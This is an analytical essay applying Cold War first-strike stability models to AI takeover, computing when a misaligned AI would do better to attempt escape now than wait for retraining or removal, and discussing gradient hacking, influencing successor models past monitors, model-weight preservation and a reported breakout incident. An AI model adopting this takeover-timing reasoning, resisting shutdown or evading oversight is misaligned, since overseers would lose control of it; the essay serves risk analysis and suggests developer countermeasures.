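
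### Whether one skill could supply the rest

Bostrom argues that an edge in one domain could be enough because an AI might use one skill to gain others. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists six abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI that was very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. One that was good at hacking could steal money and hardware. Bostrom says an AI has one of these "superpowers" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization in that area, so being better than any single human hacker is not enough.

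He also suggests that a patient, unified agent with no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe even if it were strong in only a few narrow areas. That doesn't show that the same skills would overcome people trying to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to win against opposition. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how they think an AI on the internet could act in the physical world. It could pay or blackmail people to act for it, take over the digital systems that run infrastructure, and later control robots directly. They point to a language model that asked for money on the social network X to rent a server and ended up with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from its audience. They think that even an AI no smarter than a moderately gifted human genius would win, because it could copy itself almost instantly,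 think faster and work without rest.

Humanity's position against AI has been compared to that of someone playing chess against Stockfish, which beats every human. We can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat us. The comparison works for a superintelligence that is better than people at everything. But Stockfish has about as large a narrow edge as any AI could have, and its opponent can still turn off the computer. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader makes the same point about an AI that excels at finance: people would shut the stock markets, or require buyers to sign for their shares in person, before they let one trader own everything.

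Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that the obstacles the AI faces in Yudkowsky and Soares's story are also chances to stop it. In the story, the AI steals a copy of itself, runs it unobserved and gets into biology labs. Tighter security at the company would make the copy harder to steal, and tighter security at the labs would make them harder to get into. Cheap AI monitors could read the AI's messages throughout. The story opens with a system able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but skill at mathematics would not by itself give an AI control of laboratories and power plants. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that more intelligence necessarily brings correspondingly more power. Most of the growth in our ancestors' brains came long before humans gained much control over the world.

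Neither side can say how long an AI would need to turn one skill into the others. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. That assessment dates from early 2026, and models have improved since. Most of the abilities those systems lacked, such as hiding their actions and gaining access to real-world systems, are ones an AI would need in any domain.

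A narrow edge could therefore give an AI access to computer systems, the power to do great damage, and perhaps weeks or months before anyone knew what it was doing. It would not give the AI power over people who can act offline, or anyone to keep its machines running. An AI that had used its hacking to acquire money, helpers and hidden copies might have both, but its edge would no longer be narrow, and overseers would have had time to notice while it was acquiring them.

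## When a first-strike advantage gives a reason to attack

An AI that could do great damage but could not disarm humanity would resemble the superpowers of the later Cold War, neither of which could disarm the other. Strategists still worried that a superpower that expected a war might start one, because each side would do better striking first than being struck. They called this condition crisis instability, in which a crisis itself gives both sides a reason to attack.

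Weapons, exhausted leaders and misread signals can all push a crisis towards war. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at RAND, tried to measure how much of the danger comes from the weapons alone. He called this part first-strike instability, and he describes the work in a memoir that RAND published in 2008.

### Weapons that a country must use or lose

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use a capability now because waiting may mean losing it. Missiles in silos are the standard example. In 1983 a US commission under Brent Scowcroft supported putting new M-X missiles, with ten warheads each, into silos, and the United States eventually deployed 50 of them. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each silo, and each warhead worked nine times in ten, 100 warheads would destroy about 495 of the 500 American warheads. A president who waited too long would have about five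 warheads to use, instead of the 500 available by firing first. Kent admired the commission's paper politically, but thought the plan made a first strike more tempting because it put so much of the American force into so few targets.

Losing weapons matters only if it changes how the war turns out. By Kent's figures for 1983, land-based missiles carried about 2,100 of America's 10,200 strategic warheads, and submarines carried 5,200. Even after losing its silos, the United States could have retaliated from submarines at sea. The Soviet Union had about 5,700 of its 8,700 warheads on land-based missiles, so its leaders probably had more reason to worry about waiting to be attacked.

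Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It doesn't have to strike first to avoid losing its missiles, and an enemy that expects this has less to gain from attacking, since its warheads would hit empty silos. But people could mistake a false alarm for an attack and start a war, because a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between continents, and in that time they have to detect the attack, decide whether it is real, reach a leader and pass on the order.

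Launch on warning can also add to the pressure to strike first. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, considered plans that called for prompt retaliation against the enemy's leaders, command systems and nuclear forces. Such targets are easier to hit in a first strike than in a second. Leaders who doubted that they could launch in time might therefore conclude in a crisis that the plan required them to strike first.

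### Ellsberg's threshold

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), the economist Daniel Ellsberg, then at RAND, worked out how likely an enemy attack must seem before striking first is the better choice. He compared the expected results of waiting with those of launching an all-out attack.

Let q be the probability that the opponent will strike if one waits. Let a be what a side loses by attacking an opponent who would have waited, and b what it saves by attacking an opponent who would have struck. Attacking loses a with probability 1 − q and saves b with probability q. It is therefore the better choice when

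qb > (1 − q)a, or q > a/(a + b).

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". The country in the earlier example would lose ten cities in a war it started and fifty in a war its enemy started. If it would lose nothing in peace, then a is 10 and b is 40, so the threshold is 10/50, or 20 per cent. At that probability, waiting and attacking both have an expected loss of ten cities.

| Situation | Cities lost in peace | Lost by striking first | Lost if struck first | Threshold |
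|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Enemy's weapons are easier to destroy | 0 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Enemy's weapons are harder to destroy | 0 | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Peace has become costly | 5 | 10 | 50 | 11% |
| Peace costs as much as striking first | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0% |

In the fourth row, the country expects a political defeat it considers as bad as losing five cities. Both sides' weapons are the same as in the first row, but the country would now attack on about half as much evidence. If peace became worse than losing ten cities, it would attack even an enemy that was certain to wait. If both sides are in that position but still prefer mutual peace to mutual attack, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is each side's best choice whatever the other does. The first four rows describe an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace if the other keeps it,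 and attacks only if it thinks the other is likely enough to attack.

A low threshold is dangerous because warning systems sometimes produce ambiguous signals. At 4 per cent, a flock of geese on a radar screen might be enough to prompt a strike. Ellsberg also wanted waiting to look much better than striking to Soviet leaders, because American estimates of their thinking could be wrong, the situation could change quickly, and a subordinate might act without orders. A wide margin would leave room for these possibilities and give Soviet leaders more reason to guard against accidents.

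A country can raise its enemy's threshold by protecting its own weapons. Ellsberg favoured submarines, hardened or mobile missiles and bombers kept in the air, because these made an American second strike more certain without adding much to an American first strike. Unprotected missiles in Europe, which Wohlstetter had also warned against, would lower the Soviet threshold. Suppose the Soviet Union would lose 30 cities if it struck first and 50 if the United States did, which gives a threshold of 30/50, or 60 per cent. A Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of the new missiles on the ground, so they might raise Soviet losses in that case only to 31 cities. All of them would be available for an American first strike, where they might raise Soviet losses to 80. The Soviet threshold would fall to 31/80, or 39 per cent. Soviet planners would also see that the United States now had more to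 gain by attacking, so their estimate of q might rise while the threshold fell.

### A single number for both sides

Kent disliked the usual way of judging deterrence, which compared how a country would fare if it started a nuclear war with how it would fare at peace. He thought leaders in a crisis would instead compare starting a war with waiting and perhaps being struck. In 1989 he and David Thaler, a colleague at RAND, built an index on that comparison.

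According to the RAND memoir, they first defined the cost of a war to each side as the fraction of its own society that the war destroys, plus 0.3 times the fraction of the enemy's society that survives. The factor of 0.3 reflects their assumption that a government cares more about protecting its own people than about hurting the enemy's. If each side loses 70 per cent, the cost to each is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79.

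The index is then

The calculation divides each country's cost of striking first by its cost of being struck first, then multiplies the US ratio by the Soviet ratio.

The index runs from 0, when one side could escape all cost by striking first, to 1, when striking first helps neither side. Suppose whichever side strikes first loses 40 per cent of its society and destroys 80 per cent of the other's. The cost of striking first is 0.46 and the cost of being struck first is 0.98, a ratio of 0.47. With the same ratio on both sides, the index is 0.22. If better-protected forces mean that the first striker loses 70 per cent and the other side 75 per cent, each ratio rises to 0.92 and the index to 0.85.

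Because the index assigns peace a loss of zero, each ratio is also that side's Ellsberg threshold, and the index is the product of the two thresholds. The product doesn't show how the thresholds differ. Two thresholds of 50 per cent produce an index of 0.25, but so do thresholds of 25 and 100 per cent, where one side is much quicker to attack and the other would never do so. The index also doesn't account for one side finding peace harder to bear because it is losing a regional war. Kent used the index mainly to compare one set of forces with another, and didn't claim that any particular score was safe.

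Kent found that sending submarines to sea and moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons made a first strike less attractive, because fewer weapons remained exposed. Many people had thought that putting nuclear forces on alert made war more likely. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) concluded that the existing American and Soviet forces were not unduly unstable, and that merely cutting their numbers might make them less stable. A country with fewer submarines, for instance, may have too few at sea on an ordinary day. Kent also found that some cheating on arms treaties would improve stability, because an enemy can't target hidden missiles.

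Missile defence could increase the incentive to strike first. In one of Kent's hypothetical cases, the United States has 5,000 missile warheads, the Soviet Union has 7,000, and each side's defences can stop 3,800. If the United States strikes first, Soviet defences stop all the warheads accurate enough to destroy silos. The Soviet Union then retaliates with all 7,000 of its warheads, and 3,200 get through. If the Soviet Union strikes first, it destroys enough American missiles to leave 3,800 warheads for retaliation, and Soviet defences stop them all. In this case, the Soviet Union can protect itself from missiles only by attacking first. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that nationwide defences generally eroded stability, although a small system for stopping accidental launches might not.

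Davis, who worked at RAND at the same time, thought that such calculations received too much attention. He wrote short stories in which a leader plausibly decides on a first strike, then compared them with psychological research on bad decisions. Most of the paths to a first strike that he found involved desperation and fatalism. A leader who has decided that total war is inevitable has in effect set q to 1, which is above any threshold below 100 per cent. Davis therefore wanted advisers to keep reminding leaders that a first strike would not save their country either. In Ellsberg's terms, they would be reminding leaders that b is small, because going first saves little if the country is ruined either way.

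### Whether a bargain can hold

Ellsberg's calculation takes the value of peace as fixed, but governments can change it by bargaining. A side tempted to attack may decide not to if it receives more of what is in dispute. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked when such a bargain is possible.

War is destructive, so there is always some way to divide what is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting, as in Goldstein's example of an AI and humanity. Agreeing on a division is difficult because each side compares it with a war in which it strikes first, and they cannot both strike first.

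Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute resources worth 1, and A's share in peace is x. A wins a war with probability p1 if it strikes first and p2 if B does. War reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB.

- A can expect p1 − cA from attacking, so it keeps the peace only if x is at least p1 − cA.
- B wins with probability 1 − p2 when it strikes first, so it can expect 1 − p2 − cB from attacking. It keeps the peace only if its own share, 1 − x, is at least that much, which means that x can be at most p2 + cB.

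Some value of x satisfies both sides only if p1 − cA ≤ p2 + cB, or

p1 − p2 ≤ cA + cB.

The first-strike advantage, measured as a change in the chance of winning, must not exceed the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it strikes first (p1) and 0.4 if B does (p2), an advantage of 0.3. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A wants at least 0.6 and B wants at least 0.5, which adds up to more than the 1 there is to divide. If each side loses 0.2, A wants at least 0.5 and B at least 0.4, so both would accept any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6. That range is still narrow. With the same losses, if A won 55 per cent of the time no matter who struck first, its share could be anything from 0.35 to 0.75.

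Two sides can both prefer a bargain to attacking and still abandon it over a small fear of attack. Suppose A and B settle in the middle of the narrow range, with A receiving 0.55. If B is peaceful, A would get 0.5 by attacking and so lose 0.05. If B is about to strike, A would get 0.5 instead of 0.2 by landing its attack first, and so save 0.3. A's Ellsberg threshold is therefore 0.05/0.35, or about 14 per cent, and B's is the same. Either side would attack if it thought the chance of being attacked was higher than that.

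Fearon compares the failed bargain to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. There is no sheriff to enforce a promise not to shoot, so neither can trust the other to keep one. In many conflicts, people keep promises because they will meet again and the other side could punish a betrayal. That threat doesn't work here because the betrayed gunslinger would be dead.

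Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every bargain. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Even during the crisis, they began to worry about the military advantage only quite late, and had to weigh it against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. Fearon thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages aggravate other causes of war. When both sides would accept only a few ways of dividing what they dispute, a bluff or a misjudgement can more easily keep them from agreeing.

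Nuclear war makes the condition easier to satisfy because the costs are so high. The difference between p1 and p2 can never exceed 1, so if the combined costs are greater than the value of everything in dispute, some bargain is possible however large the advantage. Fearon also notes that striking first may improve a side's chance of winning or merely reduce its losses. Only a better chance of winning can eliminate every bargain. A country that loses ten cities instead of fifty by striking first would still be better off with some peaceful settlement. If it attacks, the reason is more likely to be fear of being attacked than the lack of an acceptable bargain.

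### The option to back down

Fear need not lead to an attack either, if a frightened government can back down. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell argued that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages. He analysed crises as games and identified four general conditions that together make a crisis completely stable, even though striking first is better than being struck.

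Being able to back down can remove a country's reason to strike first. Suppose the country in the earlier example, which would lose ten cities by striking first and fifty by being struck, could end the crisis by giving up a territory it values as much as two cities. If it thinks an attack is as likely as not, it can expect to lose 25 cities by waiting and ten by striking, so under Ellsberg's formula it should strike rather than wait. But backing down would mean a loss equal to only two cities, so striking is never its best option, however likely it thinks an attack is. If the other side can also back down with little loss, it won't strike either, and each side can work this out about the other.

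In the class of two-power games that Powell describes in *Stability and the lack of control*, the probability of an all-out nuclear war is zero, despite significant first-strike advantages. With more than two powers, the crisis is completely stable if the probability of war needed to justify a first strike is greater than (M − 1)/M, where M is the number of powers. That threshold is 67 per cent for three powers and 80 per cent for five. Failing to meet this condition does not necessarily mean that anyone will attack.

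Fear of a first strike may keep some disputes from becoming crises. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which an incentive for either side to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. The risk of nuclear war depends both on how often crises occur and on how often they end in a strike. One crisis every ten years with a 1 per cent chance of a strike is as dangerous, on average, as one every fifty years with a 5 per cent chance. Weapons that make each crisis more dangerous could therefore leave the overall risk unchanged, or lower it, if they led governments to avoid enough crises.

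Powell's result assumes that leaders remain in control. War starts only when someone decides to start it, and a side that wants to end the crisis can do so with a smaller loss than a first strike would bring. If a false alarm or a local commander can start the war, a leader's willingness to give way offers much less protection. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, therefore distinguish crises by how far leaders can control escalation, as well as by their incentives to use nuclear weapons first.

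Backing down is better than striking first only if it also makes the country safe enough from attack. Suppose a country would lose ten cities by striking first and 50 if it were attacked, and that giving up the disputed territory would be as bad as losing two cities. If it gives up the territory but still faces a chance r of attack, its expected loss is 2 + 50r cities, which is less than ten only if r is below 16 per cent. An enemy that would use the concession to prepare a better attack could push r above that level. The concession demanded can also be too great from the start, as it would be for an AI whose overseers will accept nothing short of deleting it.

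## Whether an AI would do better to act now or wait

An AI that expects its overseers to retrain or delete it may have a better chance of escaping their control if it waits. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a misaligned AI might never become sure of winning, although writers on AI risk often assume it would hide its intentions until then. Further training could change its goal, or its developer could abandon it because a better model had come out or the board had fired the chief executive. The AI therefore has to weigh a poor chance now against a better chance that may never come. Missiles in silos create similar use-it-or-lose-it pressure, but a country does not expect its missiles to improve during a crisis.

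### A model with two periods

Let p0 be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, and p1 its chance if it waits and its overseers don't remove it first. Let h be the probability that they do remove it, by shutting it down, replacing it or retraining it towards another goal. Success is worth 1 to the AI, and a failed attempt is worth 0. Peaceful removal is worth w, which is above 0 if the AI's goals would still be partly achieved without it.

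Waiting yields p1 with probability 1 − h and w with probability h, so the AI does better to act now when

p0 > (1 − h)p1 + hw.

Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding if it acts now and a 10 per cent chance if it acts later, but a 60 per cent risk of being removed while it waits. If w is 0, waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 and acting now is worth 0.05, so the AI should act now, even though it has a 95 per cent chance of failing. If w is 0.05, waiting is worth 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07, so it should wait. The two options are equal when w is about 0.017, so this attempt would be prevented if being removed were worth slightly more to the AI than a sixtieth of complete success.

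| Situation | p0 | p1 | h | w | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | Act |
| Peaceful removal is worth something | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Wait |
| Removal is less likely | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.06 | Wait |
| The AI's chance grows faster | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.08 | Wait |
| The AI would probably win already | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.39 | Act |

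The formula assumes that an AI that survives the wait will then act. If cooperating indefinitely were worth more to it than p1, it would never act. An AI has no reason to hurry if its chances are not falling and w is at least p0, however likely removal is, because both possible results of waiting are at least as good as acting now. Small consolations therefore have most effect on weak AIs and hardly matter to one with an 80 per cent chance of winning.

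### How long to wait

The same reasoning applies if the AI can act at any time. Let p be its chance of success at time t, and let h now be the rate at which overseers remove such systems, per year. If w is 0, a plan to act at time t is worth e^(−ht) × p. That value keeps rising for as long as

p′/p > h,

where p′ is the rate at which the chance is growing. The AI should wait while its chance grows proportionally faster than h.

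The value of waiting depends on how much the AI's chance of winning grows in proportion to its current chance. Going from 5 to 10 per cent doubles that chance, which justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent of being removed while it waits. Going from 90 to 95 per cent adds the same five points but justifies a risk of only about 5 per cent, so an AI that is already nearly certain to win has little reason to wait.

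If an AI's chance of success starts at zero and grows by ten percentage points a year, and h is 0.5, it should act after two years, when that chance has reached 20 per cent, though it has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long. If w is above 0, the AI should wait while p′ > h(p − w). With w at 0.1, it should wait three years and act when its chance of success is 30 per cent. These rules only compare acting now with waiting a moment longer, so an AI that expected its chance to jump suddenly, for example because it would get far more computing power next year, might wait even while its chance wasn't growing.

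Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gets a starker result by assuming that every takeover attempt succeeds. In this model, an AI earns one unit of reward per period until people shut it down. Taking over ends the risk of shutdown for good, but the AI loses a fixed amount of reward in the process. If the AI values each period's reward at 99 per cent of the previous period's and faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per period, staying under human control is worth about 50 units and taking over is worth 99 minus the loss. The AI should therefore take over if the loss is below about 49 units. Since its prospects never improve, it should act immediately or not at all. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting raised the chance of success or reduced the loss. This is usually the case for an AI of moderate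 power, which might fail.

### Training as a deadline

The forum post's author guesses that training threatens the AI's goal more than cancelled projects, failing companies and wider disasters combined. If so, h depends largely on whether goals survive training.

On one theory, an AI's goal would survive further training if the AI behaved well in order to protect it. The AI would already be earning high rewards, and changing its goal would not raise them, so training would improve its skills and leave the goal unchanged. Carlsmith, in *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, calls this the crystallization hypothesis and doubts it. He imagines a trillionaire who offers an altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks in a desert for a million years, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to good stacking. The altruist plans to give the money away, and stacks as well as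 possible so that the machine has no reason to alter that plan. But after a million years the altruist might well have come to love neat stacks of bricks, because values are hard to separate from habits and skills.

Training also does little to keep a hidden goal from changing. An AI that wants to escape and make paperclips would behave in training just like one that wants to escape and make staples, so training could turn one into the other without lowering its reward. Carlsmith credits this point to the researcher Katja Grace.

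In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) measured how training changes traits that the reward does not target. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, adding a user's hint to each question and rewarding only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in tests. For traits that show in a model's outputs, the change in the average level after a training step equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step changes each output's probability. A trait therefore spreads if it tends to occur in the outputs that training reinforces. However, following hints is very different from having a long-term goal, and a perfectly concealed goal would not show in the outputs at all. This mechanism would neither strengthen nor weaken such a goal, but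 the goal could still drift.

Larger models also change during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's o3 from early to late in one training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with whatever they believed their grader wanted. An AI with some other goal might reasonably expect long training of this kind to replace that goal with a desire for high scores.

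The AI might tolerate a small change to its values. Carlsmith's example is a paperclip maximizer that training turns into a maximizer of blue paperclips. The later AI would waste some resources on paint, but the earlier one would still much prefer it to most other agents. In the two-period model, this means multiplying p1 by the share of its value that survives. If the risk of removal is 40 per cent and w is 0, the AI in the example should wait only if later success would be worth at least 83 per cent as much by its present standards. Small changes also add up, since ten changes that each preserve 90 per cent of the value would together preserve only 35 per cent, and the AI halfway through may no longer care about what the first one wanted.

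An AI might try to protect its goal by arranging to perform badly whenever the goal changed, so that training would steer away from such changes. Researchers usually call this gradient hacking, and Carlsmith thinks it would be hard for any system that was not wildly superhuman. If an AI learns to do it before it can attempt a takeover, h falls and much of the urgency disappears. Otherwise, the training that raises p1 also raises h.

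A failed escape could change the AI's goal more than training would, since developers who caught it would probably retrain it heavily. Carlsmith therefore thinks an AI that doubts its goal would survive training could still do better to play along.

### Whether a successor would carry on

Removal matters less to an AI if its replacement wants the same things. Carlsmith illustrates this with three hypothetical models, GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8, trained a year apart. GPT-6 wants to make data structure X. It cannot escape, but GPT-8 will be able to, and GPT-6 gains from that escape only if GPT-8 also cares about data structure X.

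GPT-6 could try to bring this about by influencing how GPT-7 is trained, if its developer used it for AI research. It would have to know how to instil the goal, find an opportunity and avoid the monitors, and GPT-7 would then have to do the same with GPT-8. The models might also turn out alike because their developer trained them in similar ways. If GPT-6 put the chance of a shared goal at 50 per cent and GPT-8's chance of success at 40 per cent, its w would be 0.2, four times what the AI in the original example could expect from acting now. GPT-6 might then help GPT-8 escape and make no attempt of its own. Carlsmith also considers AIs that would help other AIs succeed without expecting those AIs to share their goals.

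Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives reasons to expect a much lower w. He argues that a more capable AI threatens its predecessor in the same way it threatens people. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal into shape. It then trains a better AI with the same reward, but its successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but it diverts metal from bending, the only activity the old AI values. Even an exact copy could be a rival if each AI valued only the metal it bent itself.

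Salib thinks that recognizing this danger is easier than building an improved AI, and that giving the improved AI the right goals is harder still. An AI would therefore probably understand the risk long before it could solve it, and would put off improving itself. He takes this as a reason to lower estimates of existential risk. But an AI that refused to improve itself could stop its developer from training a successor only by acting first, and its own chance of success would grow more slowly while it waited. With p1 and w both low, it would have more reason to act early.

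### Whether stored weights make removal reversible

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who keeps them can run the model again. Deleting the weights is permanent, but a developer can retire a model without deleting them.

The difference came up after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*, OpenAI shelved the unreleased model involved. Some people on social media thought future AIs would draw a dangerous lesson from this. They alluded to a parable in which lateness and treason are both punishable by death, so anyone who is late has nothing to lose by rebelling.

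A 2026 post, *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior*, replied that the comparison mostly fails because well-behaved models are soon retired too. The median OpenAI or Anthropic model has stayed in public use for about 1.5 years, recent ones for less, and internal research versions usually for even less. OpenAI kept the weights of the model it withdrew. The post argues that, as long as a model's weights still exist and it has goals in the wider world, nearly all the value for it lies in a long future in which nobody accidentally builds a superintelligence that destroys everything.

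The argument depends entirely on w. If w were 0, meaning that the AI regarded retirement as a total loss, rapid retirement would be a reason to hurry. A median life of 1.5 years implies, at a constant rate, a 37 per cent risk of retirement each year. Such an AI should then wait another year only if its chance of success would grow by at least 59 per cent, for instance from 5 to 8 per cent. The post shows that misbehaving adds little to the risk of retirement the AI already faces, but that existing risk would be enough to give this AI a reason to hurry.

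Anthropic has tried to make retirement less of a loss for its models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview models before retirement and record their preferences, but not to act on them. Anthropic made these commitments partly because some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the step small and cheap. He noted the concern that it ties the models' fortunes to Anthropic's, and suggested that the company arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closed.

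Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model, and that the model has a newsletter for its essays because it asked for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic has not promised the same to every model, since the cost rises with each one it keeps running.

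Storage alone gives an AI only the possibility of running again. If it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that people would revive it and let it achieve a fifth of what it wanted, w would be 0.02, just above the 0.017 needed for the AI in the original example to wait. A promise of revival could therefore prevent some attempts even if the AI thought there was only a small chance that people would keep it.

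The effect is probably weakest for an AI whose goals alarm people, which is where it would be most useful. Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available partly because it considered the model unusually well aligned when it was released. People have much less reason to revive an AI with alarming goals, and such an AI could work this out. The commitment also doesn't clearly cover every intermediate version of a model in training, so it offers little to an AI that expects training to change its goal.

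### What an AI could get without a takeover

A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* objected that an AI could also trade with people, seek legal rights, or argue publicly for its values. The AI's writings might keep influencing people even after its developer deleted it. These strategies would let the AI be open about its goals, and might suit it better than a takeover that would probably fail.

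Whether an alternative to seizing power would suit an AI depends on what it wants. Carlsmith compares an AI's best way of seizing power with its best alternative, and argues that writers on AI risk often neglect the alternative. They treat instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for most goals, as reason enough for an AI to seize it. But power can be useful to an AI without being worth trying to seize, just as most people could use a billion dollars but few start the kind of company that might earn it.

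Carlsmith contrasts two AIs that like paperclips. One wants as many as possible and values each equally. It might make a dozen before its developers caught it and changed its goal, or 10^70 if it took over the world. Compared with 10^70 paperclips, any peaceful outcome is worth almost nothing to it, and w is close to 0. The other AI mainly wants at least one paperclip to exist. A dozen now would give it nearly everything it wants, so a small chance of ruling the world would add little.

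How soon the AI wants results also affects the choice. An AI that cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months gains nothing from an escape that becomes possible in a year, so it will either act now or settle for what it can get by cooperating. A more patient AI might foresee a time when many AIs with different goals compete for power. If it expected to get only a tenth of the gains from a successful uprising then, it should multiply p1 by 0.1, which makes both an early attempt and a peaceful bargain more attractive.

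The AI may also dislike what a takeover requires, such as lying or hurting people. If this dislike reduces its payoff by 0.02 whether it acts now or later, acting now in the original case is worth 0.03 and waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032, which is just enough to make it wait. Developers can therefore influence the decision without giving an AI perfect values, by making attempts less likely to succeed, making peaceful cooperation more rewarding, or making the AI more averse to certain actions.

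### Early attempts and misjudged chances

If waiting is risky enough, the first AI to attempt a takeover may be much weaker than the ones people usually imagine. *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that it might be worse than humans at many mental tasks and far better at others. People would have a better chance of defeating it, and a failed attempt would warn them about later systems.

Such a warning would be risky to obtain, because an attempt might succeed. If ten AIs each made an independent attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 40 per cent. Overseers would have to respond to the early failures well enough to lower the remaining AIs' chances. Tighter controls could reduce p1 for those AIs and encourage them to wait for a better opportunity, but a higher risk of removal would push them to act sooner.

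The Hugging Face breach was not an attempted takeover, but it shows how uneven the response might be. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a substantial reaction that included new security protocols and a pause in some training. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted the company on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

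A lack of early takeover attempts would be hard to interpret. An AI would make no attempt if it were satisfied with cooperation, or if its chances of success were growing quickly enough to justify waiting. An AI might also become capable of a takeover before any situation led it to consider one, and decide to attempt one only once it was much stronger.

All of this assumes that the AI estimates its chances accurately. Like a country planning a disarming strike, it could not test its estimates by rehearsing the whole attack. Suppose its true chances of success are 0.5 per cent now and 1 per cent later, with a 60 per cent risk of removal if it waits and w at 0.01. Waiting is worth 0.010, twice as much as acting. If the AI overestimates both chances tenfold, acting seems to be worth 0.05 and waiting only 0.046, so it attacks with a 99.5 per cent chance of failing. Among many AIs with equally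 poor prospects, the most overconfident would tend to act first.

Commenters on the forum post disagreed about how common such mistakes would be. One expected any AI with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity to think quite rationally. Another replied that training might make an AI good at understanding the world without making it good at reasoning about its own values and future selves. *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* raises the possibility that models will repeat the mistake its author thinks people made about retirement. Some AIs would then break out too early and others would wait too long, and people would mostly hear about the ones that broke out.

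## How mutual fear of attack can grow

An opponent's readiness to attack may depend on how much it fears being attacked. The calculations so far leave this out because they treat the danger from the other side as fixed. Ellsberg's country compares its threshold with a given chance of attack, and an AI deciding whether to wait faces a given risk of removal. Reciprocal fear is fear of attack that grows because each side knows the other also fears attack.

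Schelling examined the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which he reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a further chapter on remedies. He imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can see this, which gives him a reason to shoot, and the burglar can see that too. A temptation too weak to cause an attack by itself might grow with each round of "he thinks I think he will attack" until one of them fires. Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen to two people who reason correctly, or only to people who panic.

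### When small fears do not multiply

Schelling first tried writing the regress as a list of probabilities: the chance that the burglar simply wants to shoot, the chance that he thinks the householder wants to, and so on. He gave this up because each probability was a separate guess, so the list could not show how one fear produces another.

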